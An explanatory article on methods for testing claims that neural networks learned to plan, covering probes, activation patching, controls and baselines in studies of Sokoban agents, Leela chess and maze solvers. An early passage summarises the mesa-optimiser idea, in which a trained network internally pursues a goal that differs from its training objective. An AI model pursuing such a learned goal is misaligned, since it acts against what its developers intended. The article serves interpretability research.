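# Negative controls, baselines and replication for claims that neural networks learned to plan

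## What a claim of learned planning asserts, and what else could explain the evidence

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out where possible courses of action would lead. Chess programs have long done this with an explicit procedure that generates sequences of moves, scores the positions they reach, and plays the move with the best prospects. Recently, several research groups have claimed that neural networks with no built-in planning procedure can learn to do something similar from training that only rewards good actions or correct predictions. Any planning would take place in the activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. These numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers have to infer that a network is planning, and most of the evidence for this also has a simpler explanation.

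### Planning, look-ahead, search and heuristics

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. "Model-free" means that the agent has no explicit world model, which is a separate component that computes which state follows an action. Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually require such a component, but Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences. Evaluation is the hardest of their conditions to demonstrate, and their evidence for it is mostly examples in which a plan changes after it runs into a problem.

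Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, make the weaker claim that the network looks ahead, meaning that it uses information about future moves to choose the present one. They test this along a single line of play and state that they do not test for search, which they define as comparing several lines. Look-ahead does not imply search, because a network could follow one promising line three moves deep without comparing it with another. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the same network considers several lines.

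The alternative to all of these is a heuristic, a rule that maps features of the current state to an action without working out the consequences. A chess network might learn to play knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, only by recognizing how the pieces are arranged. A large network can store many such rules and add up their outputs.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) instead defined planning by its effects. They proposed that an agent that plans should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. They asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should not count as planning because of how it works internally. Perhaps the inner workings don't matter to someone who cares only about performance. But a rich enough set of heuristics might produce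 the same behaviour, so later researchers examined the activations themselves.

The difference also matters for safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search. A trained network that does run such a search is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and these goals would lead to different behaviour only once the doors were blue. The agent could then competently pursue the wrong goal.

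Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect learned search in some tasks. In their toy model, training has P units of optimisation to use on a task with N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that performs x units of optimisation in every situation uses f(x) of those units. Each situation then receives (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the share from training shrinks and the network's own contribution dominates. The model makes search plausible in chess or in varied puzzles, but it is not evidence that a given network searches. Proof of look-ahead would not show that a network is a mesa-optimiser either, since their definition also requires a search and a represented objective.

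### Sokoban, chess and mazes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained an agent called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play it. Its core is a stack of recurrent layers, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, so every square has its own list of numbers (32 per layer in the agent that Bush and colleagues study). The common version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learns from reward, with no built-in model of how boxes move. Researchers can also give it extra computation by making it stand still for a few steps, called thinking steps, before it acts.

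Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search, a program that explores sequences of moves and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without the search, and "Leela" here means that network. It takes one position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Leela is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes the words of a text, with separate activations for each square. Without any search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela was trained on tree searches that an earlier model had run, which makes every result about it harder to interpret. It could match what those searches found by learning to search, or by learning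 to recognise what searches tend to find.

Maze solvers mark a path on an image instead of taking actions. In the task that *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduces, the network receives an image with white corridors, black walls, a green start and a red end, and has to mark every pixel of the optimal path. One wrong pixel counts as a failure. Recurrent solvers apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and researchers can allow more repetitions in testing than in training. In an example from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), the output narrows from two routes to one over successive repetitions, and *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports that a network trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved one of 801 × 801. The networks seem to have learned an algorithm, but it need not be one that compares routes. In a maze without loops, a solver can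 fill in dead ends until only the path remains. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) therefore usefully extends earlier tests, which had varied only the size of the maze, by adding mazes with loops and varying whether the start lies in a dead end.

### Probes, interventions and activation patching

One puzzle from Jenner and colleagues illustrates the main tools. White wins only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain some information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

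A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a quantity from activations, here the square of White's following move, while Leela's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, the linear probe, takes the activations at one place as a list g. It learns a list of weights w for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score w·g. Jenner and colleagues use a slightly richer form that relates the activations of two squares. If the probe picks h4 in this puzzle and does equally well on puzzles outside its training set, the activations contain information from which the rook move can be worked out, though Leela may not use that information.

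To test whether the network uses this information, the researcher changes the activations on h4, for instance by setting them to zero, and observes whether the knight move becomes less likely. Bush and colleagues intervene in a more directed way on the Sokoban agent. They add a probe's weights for a chosen answer to a square's activations, which should make the agent represent that answer there, and then check whether the agent follows the route that the altered plan implies.

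Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. The researcher runs Leela on the puzzle and on a corrupted copy, in which a small change to the pieces makes another move best. She then runs the original puzzle again with the activation on h4 copied from the corrupted run. Jenner and colleagues measure the effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to that move. A fall of 2 takes p from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. If the fall is large for h4 and small for unrelated squares, this indicates that h4 held information needed to choose the move. If the corrupted copy differs greatly from the original, patching almost any square will lower the log odds. Jenner and colleagues therefore select small changes that alter Leela's preferred move but hardly affect a weaker version of the network.

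### Negative and positive controls

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a laboratory screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. Some samples receive a test compound. The negative controls receive nothing and should grow biofilm, while the positive controls receive an antibiotic known to prevent it completely. If no biofilm grows even in the untreated samples, its absence under a test compound is not evidence that the compound works. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic, the experiment cannot detect inhibition, and a compound that seems to fail may work.

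In research on planning, a negative control is a case without planning, where a sound test should find none. An example would be a network that plays by heuristics alone. A positive control is a network known to plan. Hubinger and colleagues mention one candidate, TreeQN, an agent with a tree search built into its computation of action values. A baseline is the score on the same measure that a simpler explanation can account for.

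A negative control must also be open to the same errors as the case of interest. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set this condition for epidemiology in *Negative controls and how to use them*, and it applies to claims of learned planning too. An untrained copy of Leela does not plan, but it does not know any chess either, so a difference between it and the trained network may reflect any kind of chess skill. Even a well-chosen control gives limited assurance because, as another epidemiological article, *Negative controls*, warns, opposing biases can cancel each other and make the control appear unbiased.

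### Rival explanations and their controls

Six rival explanations recur in this field. The table pairs each with the control that tests it.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The probe does the work itself | The same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input | Similar accuracy without the trained activations |
| The intervention merely disrupts the network | Random changes of equal size; the same change in other places | Similar effects on behaviour |
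| Any competent network would pass | Comparison networks that play well without search | The comparison networks pass too |
| The result is an accident of one training run | Networks from new training seeds | Most new networks lack the effect |
| The result depends on one group's choices | Replication by another group | The effect disappears under other reasonable choices |
| The network recognises patterns several moves long | No single control | No single result decides |

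A probe is itself a trained model, and it may calculate the answer from the position instead of finding it in the activations. Bush and colleagues therefore trained matching probes on the raw board to measure how well the position alone predicts the future. Jenner and colleagues also trained baseline probes, but on a copy of Leela with random weights, to measure how much a probe gains from the network's architecture before any learning. Probes on a trained network can beat either baseline even if the network doesn't plan, for instance because its activations mark threats and weak squares from which a probe can guess the next moves.

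Interventions need controls because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. As controls, Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions with vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length, and Jenner and colleagues patched the other squares of the board. A general disturbance is less able to explain a more specific predicted effect, so it is stronger evidence if an agent takes the longer route described by an inserted plan than if it fails.

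Competence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Any agent that plays consistently has predictable future moves, and a probe may pick up that regularity whatever its cause. A comparison network can reveal this only if there are independent grounds for thinking that it does not plan. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard image-processing architecture, as well as in the DRC. Either planning arises easily in Sokoban or the test is too easy to pass, and the ResNet result does not show which.

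A training seed is the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its data, so a new seed gives a new network. Error bars can mislead readers about how much results vary between networks. Bush et al. and Jenner et al. each trained five copies of their main probes, but on one principal network, so the spread measures variation between probes and doesn't show what a second network would have learned. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) analysed one DRC closely and then checked four others that had been trained independently.

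Networks that one group trains from several seeds still share that group's choice of puzzles, filters and measures of success. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed the DRC from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which is a different network from the one that Bush and colleagues trained. However, the two lines of work are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both the Bush and the Taufeeque papers.

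Learned multi-move patterns are the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. Suppose Leela was trained on thousands of positions in which a knight sacrifice draws a pawn away and lets a rook give mate. It might store the whole sequence as one pattern and activate g6, the knight's square, and h4, the rook's square, together whenever the right features are present. A probe would then detect the rook move, patching h4 would make the knight move less likely, and a network trained from another seed might well learn the same pattern. Jenner and colleagues discard puzzles that a weaker version of Leela can solve, which removes many easy patterns but keeps any that only the stronger network has learned.

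This reading is less likely if the network succeeds in positions unlike anything in training, or if its plans improve with extra computation. A mechanism traced in the weights is stronger evidence against it; Taufeeque and colleagues describe one in the DRC that extends paths square by square. Yet the boundary between heuristics and planning is not sharp. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela, cites work by Nikankin and colleagues in which neural networks do arithmetic through ensembles of heuristics, although a general algorithm exists. Short patterns that chain together, each supplying the next move, begin to resemble planning, and part of the dispute is then about the definition. The evaluation condition of Bush and colleagues is the most usable dividing line because it can be tested by changing only the consequences at the far end of a line of play and seeing whether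 the network abandons its first move.

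## Choosing comparison networks that do not search

A network used as a comparison to test a claim of planning should not plan, but it should be about as good at the task as the network under study. These requirements conflict because the networks that most certainly do not plan play worst, and nobody can be sure that a network could play Sokoban very well without planning. Untrained and half-trained networks are therefore the weakest comparisons, although they are the easiest to obtain. Stronger comparisons need a special architecture or training method.

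### Untrained networks and early checkpoints

An untrained network certainly has no learned plan, but it has no skill either, so it serves mainly as a baseline for probes.

An early checkpoint is a closer match, since it can play a little and has learned from the same data, but it may already have begun to plan. Bush and colleagues found that most of the DRC's plan-like representations emerged within the first 50 million of 250 million transitions (steps in the game). *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that thinking steps first helped the network within 70 million steps of training.

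Bush and colleagues followed the agent through training, saving a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million and taking two measurements at each. First, they measured how well probes could predict, from each square's activations, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. They trained new probes for every checkpoint because the correct answers depend on how the agent behaves at that stage. They scored the probes by macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses for each answer and then averages over the answers, so that the very common "never" does not dominate. Second, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the checkpoint solved with five thinking steps before its first move than without them.

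The two measurements correlated strongly. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra computation only once these representations have formed, and take this as a sign that it plans with them.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Suppose two quantities each rise steadily from 0 to 1, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Their correlation across evenly spaced checkpoints is about (1/12)/(1/12 + σ²). If σ is 0.1, the correlation is about 0.89, even though neither quantity affects the other.

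Both measurements could easily improve with general skill, whether the agent gains that skill by planning or by collecting heuristics. A weak agent wanders, so its future moves are hard to predict from anything, and it is too far from solving a medium level for five thinking steps to help. The 50 checkpoints also come from one training run, so they are not independent observations.

The result may also depend on which stretch of training is chosen. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that, in a separately trained DRC, thinking steps later became less helpful on medium levels and more helpful on hard ones, perhaps because the agent could already solve most medium levels without them. Bush and colleagues' probe scores still rose slightly after 50 million transitions. If thinking steps also became less helpful to their agent on medium levels, the correlation on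 those levels would weaken or even reverse later in training, with no change in how the agent works.

A better analysis would remove the shared trend and compare the changes from one checkpoint to the next. If thinking time is useful because of the representations, unusually large jumps in probe score should coincide with unusually large jumps in extra levels solved in several training runs.

### Smaller networks and matching on skill

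A smaller, fully trained network behaves more consistently than an early checkpoint, but it is not a safe negative control either. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that its main findings also hold for DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and runs through it once per move.

Bush and colleagues tested two other variants after 100 million transitions. DRC(1,9), which has one layer and runs through it nine times per move, solved 84.9 per cent of unseen levels. Five thinking steps let it solve 0.8 per cent more of the medium levels. DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs through them once per move, solved 94.2 per cent of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve 5.3 per cent more of the medium levels. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in both.

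DRC(9,1) was also the stronger player, so its larger gain from thinking steps could come from skill alone rather than from depth. Comparing the networks at equal skill would help to separate the two explanations. A researcher could find an earlier checkpoint of DRC(9,1) that solves about 85 per cent of unseen levels without thinking steps, and compare it with DRC(1,9). If the checkpoint still gains much more from thinking steps, general skill is a poor explanation for the gap.

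The same procedure works for probe scores and interventions. The solve rate is only a rough measure of skill, so it makes sense to match the networks on solution length too, and to run the tests on levels that both networks solve. Otherwise one network may look more predictable only because it takes shorter routes.

When skill comes from planning, matching networks on skill can also match them on planning. Within one architecture, all checkpoints that solve 85 per cent of levels may plan about equally well, which would leave nothing to compare. Matching is therefore most informative between architectures or training methods that could reach the same skill in different ways.

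### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network keeps no memory between moves, so its output stays the same if the board does, and thinking steps can't help it. Any planning has to happen in one pass through the layers. Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with two feed-forward networks, a plain convolutional network (CNN) and a ResNet, and with several other designs. The table shows each network's number of parameters and the share of unseen Sokoban levels it solved after 20 million and after a billion steps of training.

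| Network | Design | Solved at 20 million steps | Solved at 1 billion steps | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a memory for each square | 80% | 99% | 2.0 million |
| ResNet | Feed-forward | 14% | 96% | 52.6 million |
| CNN | Feed-forward | 25% | 92% | 2.1 million |
| I2A | Simulates future steps with a learned model | 21% | 84% | 7.8 million |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, without a spatial layout | 5% | 74% | 2.2 million |
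| ATreeC | Built-in tree search | 1% | 57% | 3.3 million |
| VIN | Built-in value iteration | 12% | 56% | 0.06 million |

All three designs with built-in planning mechanisms solved fewer levels than the plain CNN, so the solve rate is a poor measure of whether a network plans. The DRC had a large lead over the ResNet early in training, but by the end the ResNet failed on 4 per cent of levels and the DRC on 1 per cent. A comparison after 20 million steps would therefore mostly reflect how fast the two networks learn. The ResNet also needed about 26 times as many parameters, which would give it more room to store heuristics.

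The ranking changes with the task. On a 32 × 32 grid where the agent only has to walk around obstacles to reach a goal, VIN solved 80 per cent after a million steps, against 30 for the DRC and 3 for the CNN. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent, VIN 97 and the CNN 90. The Sokoban figures are also only a rough comparison, because Guez and colleagues tuned the DRC's training settings on Sokoban, and their I2A result is below the 90 per cent originally reported, which they attribute partly to differences in training.

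Guez and colleagues' comparison of recurrent designs is more useful for claims about planning. They gave trained networks up to ten thinking steps. Five DRC networks improved by about 5 per cent on medium levels, while the LSTM without a spatial layout did not improve. Memory alone therefore does not produce this improvement. The LSTM is still a poor negative control, because it plays so much worse. They also varied how the DRC divides nine layers' worth of computation. A network with nine separate layers learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up about as good, whereas one with a single layer repeated nine times did less well. The single-layer network has no more parameters than DRC(1,1), so this comparison does not separate the effect of repetition from that of capacity.

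### Limiting how far a network can look

The comparison networks described so far might plan even if nobody intended them to. A researcher can get a firmer guarantee against this by choosing an architecture in which certain information can't arrive in time.

In a convolutional network whose layers all use 3 × 3 kernels, each layer computes a square's activations from that square and its eight neighbours in the previous layer. Each layer therefore extends the region that can affect a square by one square in every direction. After k layers, a square's activations depend only on squares at most k rows and k columns away. With nine layers, this region is 19 × 19 squares, so a box 14 rows or columns away cannot affect the square's activations.

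This applies to the DRC with some adjustments. Taufeeque and colleagues describe 3 × 3 kernels in its recurrent layers, and DRC(3,3) applies three layers three times per move, so these layers can carry information nine cells in one pass. The convolutions that process the image beforehand add a little reach. If the memory starts empty, a box 14 cells away is out of reach in the first pass. One thinking step adds a second pass, which extends the limit to 18 cells and brings the box into range. Any plan at the square should therefore not depend on the box after the first pass, but may after the second.

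The limit is no use on small boards such as the 8 × 8 playable area of standard Sokoban levels, where no two squares are more than seven cells apart. A test would need something like the 13 × 17 level that the DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* solved after its output layers were replaced. The limit also applies to straight-line distance, not route length. A winding route of 30 steps can stay within nine cells of its start, so a nine-layer network can receive information about all of it. A mechanism that extends a path by one square per layer couldn't trace the whole route in one pass, but a stored pattern might still cover it.

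Two common components break the limit:

- Global pooling takes the maximum and the average of each channel over the whole board and feeds the result back to every square. Suppose that one channel is high wherever a box is stuck in a corner. Its maximum tells every square that there is a stuck box somewhere, however far away. The DRC includes such a step, called pool-and-inject, and its output arrives at the next repetition, well before the ninth layer. It compresses the board into a short list of numbers, so it carries little detail about where things are, but the strict guarantee is gone.
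- A dense layer connects every square to every one of its units. The DRC and the ResNets have one just before the output, which means that the chosen action can depend on a box anywhere. The limit then still holds for the activations that a probe reads at one square, provided that there is no pooling, but it doesn't hold for behaviour.

Guez and colleagues found that a DRC without pool-and-inject learned more slowly at first but reached the same performance. It would make a good comparison network because it is nearly as skilled as the standard agent, and information can travel only a known distance across the board before the dense layer. To limit its behaviour in the same way, the researcher would have to replace the dense layer with one that reads only the squares around the player.

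### Removing the incentive to prepare

Another approach leaves the architecture alone and changes what training rewards. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, apply it to transformers that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They distinguish two explanations for why information about later tokens can often be read from a model's activations at the current one. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position that is useful only later. In the breadcrumbs account, it computes what it needs for the current prediction, which happens to be useful later too.

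Ordinary training encourages pre-caching. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ the prediction error at position j. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, sums the effects of θᵢ on ℓⱼ for the current position (j = i) and all later ones (j > i). Wu and colleagues keep only the j = i terms and call this myopic training. The model can still read its earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts the weights to make those activations more useful for later predictions. The difference in error between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

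The first test of the method used an artificial task that requires preparation. Each position receives a random number x, and the model sometimes has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer transformer does well only if it computes each sine in advance, before it has any use for the result. In one version of the task, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, close to the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. The task is a positive control because it shows that the method detects preparation where preparation is required.

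On ordinary text the gap was small. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use no earlier context scored 5.33. So the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, even though its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models. They found more pre-caching in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but those experiments started from models that had already been trained normally.

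For a probe study, a myopic model is a more demanding baseline than an untrained one because it is competent. Its activations may contain a lot of information about the future, even though training gave it no incentive to encode that information. If a probe predicts later steps equally well in an ordinary model and a myopic one, its success isn't evidence that the ordinary model prepares for those steps.

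But myopic training does not generally remove look-ahead. A myopic network can still work out future consequences if this improves its present output. Leela processes each position in one pass and keeps nothing for the next, so there is no gradient between passes for myopic training to remove. In the DRC, Guez and colleagues normally carry the gradient back through 20 steps, and the equivalent of myopic training would be to stop it from passing between moves. This would no longer train the agent to store a plan in memory for later moves, but rewards would still depend on what happens later, so the agent could still benefit from planning afresh at each move.

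*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained to predict only the next token with models trained to predict several tokens at once, which gives them more incentive to look ahead. On the PF-Long task, the activations of both kinds of model contained comparatively large amounts of information about tokens further ahead. On the CFG task, this information declined steadily with distance. Training a model only on next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a negative control, because some tasks seem to produce forward-looking computation under either objective.

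### Agents known to plan

Positive controls require agents that are known to plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four agents in Sokoban. MuZero plans explicitly by running a tree search on a learned model of the game. Thinker also has a learned model, but learns how to use it. The paper classed the DRC as an implicit planner and the IMPALA agent, a feed-forward convolutional network, as a non-planner.

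For each type they trained three agents from different seeds, and trained predictors to name the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The predictor for MuZero was right 40 per cent of the time when it received only the current board and action, and 87 per cent when it also received the most visited line from MuZero's search. Thinker's plans brought a similar improvement.

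The activations of the DRC and of IMPALA both improved prediction only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The prediction test clearly distinguishes the explicit planners from the other agents, but it doesn't distinguish the supposed implicit planner (DRC) from the supposed non-planner (IMPALA).

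MuZero is also an easier case than the DRC. Its predictor received simulated positions and actions in order, whereas a plan in the DRC would be encoded in unlabelled activations. The 87 per cent therefore shows that a predictor can use a plan it is given, but is little evidence of whether it could find a hidden one. A fairer positive control would encode a known planning process in unlabelled activations.

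VIN comes close to being a good positive control. Its layers repeatedly update an estimate of each square's value using the estimates for neighbouring squares. It reached 97 per cent on the 32 × 32 grid, so a researcher could test probes and interventions on it there. It reached only 56 per cent on Sokoban, which makes it a weak control for that game. It also computes values for squares rather than listing sequences of actions, so a probe for routes might miss what it does. A useful set of positive controls would therefore include more than one kind of planner.

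### The ResNet that also passes

Bush and colleagues call their evidence of planning in the ResNet preliminary. The network has 24 blocks with two convolutions each and no pooling, and they trained it for 250 million transitions. Probes that read a single square got better at predicting box pushes up to about the tenth block and the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth, then got worse.

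They also show the decoded plans for four levels. In two, the network had a working plan by the tenth block. In one of these, it first assigned two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. They also added the probes' directions to the activations to steer the agent onto a longer route, as they had done with the DRC, but here they had to multiply the added vectors by four. The interventions worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later ones.

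The ResNet may really be planning. With 48 convolutions, it can carry out many steps of computation in a single pass, and it could work out the box routes before the agent's movements. Bush and colleagues suggest that it forms a first plan in the lowest block and then refines it, which would explain why early interventions work so well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, from another group, provides some support. It also reports a plan representation with causal effects in its own ResNet, although none of its other main findings carried over from the DRC.

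The other interpretation is that the tests can't distinguish networks that plan from networks that don't. Features in deep networks often become more useful over the first layers, whether or not the network plans. Chung and colleagues had used a similar kind of agent as their example of one that doesn't plan. If the tests find planning in every network that plays well, a positive result for the DRC shows little more than that it plays well.

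The intervention's success in the first block gives some reason to take this seriously. If the ResNet's convolutions are 3 × 3, like those of the DRC, each square's activations after the first block depend only on squares within two cells, so they can't contain a route that accounts for a distant target. The intervention may instead change how later blocks process the board. Bush and colleagues block the short route by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along it. The agent never steps onto a wall, so in the first block this vector may resemble the one for a wall. An agent that treats the short route as walled off will take the long one whether it plans or reacts.

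Several experiments could separate the two readings:

- Train a feed-forward network to imitate a simple hand-written rule, such as following the wall on the left. Its future path would be predictable, but it would have no reason to evaluate alternatives. If it passes the same probe and intervention tests, they do not discriminate.
- Check what the first-block intervention changes. If a probe for walls now reports a wall on the short route, the intervention has altered the apparent board and not just the plan.
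- Change something at the far end of a route, for instance by blocking the last square before a target seven cells away, and record when the plan at the start of the route changes. The blocked square is six cells from the start, so with two 3 × 3 convolutions per block this can't happen before the third block. If the ResNet evaluates routes, the start of the plan should change at some later point and the agent should choose another route. If it relies on local patterns, the start should often stay the same.
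- Train ResNets with different numbers of blocks and match them on skill. If the network plans step by step, shallower versions should fail first on levels that need long chains of dependent pushes. If the probes score just as well on those levels in a network too shallow to work them out, they are measuring something else.

If blocking a distant square does make the ResNet choose another route, that also changes how to interpret the DRC's results. The ResNet would no longer be a failed negative control, and planning would be something that several architectures learn in Sokoban.

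## Baselines for probes: untrained networks, raw inputs and shuffled labels

A probe can score well because the network computes the quantity being probed, because that quantity is easy to predict from the board, or because the probe itself has learned to calculate it. A single score can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers train the same kind of probe again in conditions where the network's training could not have helped, and measure how far the score falls.

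The probes have to be of the same kind because a powerful enough probe can succeed on almost anything. Leela computes its activations from the current position alone, so they contain no information about the game that the position lacks. In principle, a very large probe could run its own chess search on the raw position and predict every future move. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out more generally that an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. A probe score therefore measures how easily a probe of limited power can extract information, and it means little without a baseline that uses a probe of similar power.

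### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What the probe can use | What a clearly higher score on the trained network indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The board as the network receives it | The answer is easier to read from the activations than from the board |
| Untrained network | The board after the architecture has mixed it at random | Training made the answer easier to read |
| Hand-made features | Known heuristics, computed from the present position | The activations contain more than these heuristics |
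| Arbitrary labels | Anything that helps the probe to memorise | The probe does more than memorise |

The raw-input baseline is fair only if its probe gets input from as much of the board as the activations reflect. Activations at one square may summarise the whole board, but the raw input at that square only shows whether it holds a wall, a box or nothing. Using an untrained network as the baseline avoids much of this problem, because its layers also carry information between squares.

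Hand-made features give the most direct test of the heuristic explanation. For chess, a researcher could give the probe the piece on each square, the number of attackers and defenders, the squares from which a check is possible, and the distance to the enemy king. For Sokoban, the features could include the direction of the nearest free target and whether a box on the square would be stuck. She would train one probe on these features alone and another on the features plus the activations. If the activations add little, these heuristics are enough to explain the result, but even if they add a lot, the network may be using heuristics that she didn't think of. This baseline would be a useful addition to the chess and Sokoban studies.

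### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. To find out how much the probes could memorise, they built a control task. They assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

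| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained a tenth of a point on the real task over the linear probe, but it could also memorise far more. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. A sensible procedure is to shrink a probe until its real score starts to fall, and to report the control score at that size. The smallest probe is not always the right one, however. On a harder task about sentence structure, the probes with a hidden layer remained more accurate than the simpler ones, perhaps because ELMo stores some of that information in a form that simple probes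 can't extract.

Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words, into recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on these layers and 96.6 on ELMo's second trained layer, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. On the control task, the probe scored about 76 per cent on the untrained layers and about 65 on the trained layer. The probe could therefore rely less on word identity in the trained layer and had to get more of its accuracy from something else.

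The random layers in Hewitt and Liang's experiment had a selectivity of 20.6, which came from the trained word embeddings beneath them. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but this is too strong if it means that the layers learned to encode it. Selectivity rules out one kind of memorisation, and a separate baseline is needed to measure what training contributed.

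Critics have also questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language because it makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, making it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the activations. This measure takes the probe's complexity into account and, according to the paper, avoids the need to tune the probe.

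In a game, it is less obvious what the control labels should depend on, because a board has no direct counterpart to a word. They should depend on whatever shortcut the probe might use. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether patching with a given state succeeds. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, to measure how well the probe detects position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between state and label. Against this shuffled control, all 50 main probes had positive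 selectivity. Mean selectivity was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A researcher could apply the same idea to Leela by shuffling the third-move squares among puzzles with the same first-move square. The probe could still learn that a sacrifice on g6 is often followed by a move to the h-file, but not which puzzles this applies to. In Sokoban, the researcher could assign a fixed random direction to every local arrangement of walls, boxes and targets to measure how many of these pairings the probe can memorise.

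Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset makes memorised labels useless on new puzzles, so even a huge probe falls to the score it could get from the label frequencies alone. If it scores higher, there is a mistake in the experiment, such as the same puzzles appearing in both the training and test sets. A complete shuffle is therefore an easy way to find errors, but on held-out data it doesn't show whether a probe is too large.

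### The third move in chess

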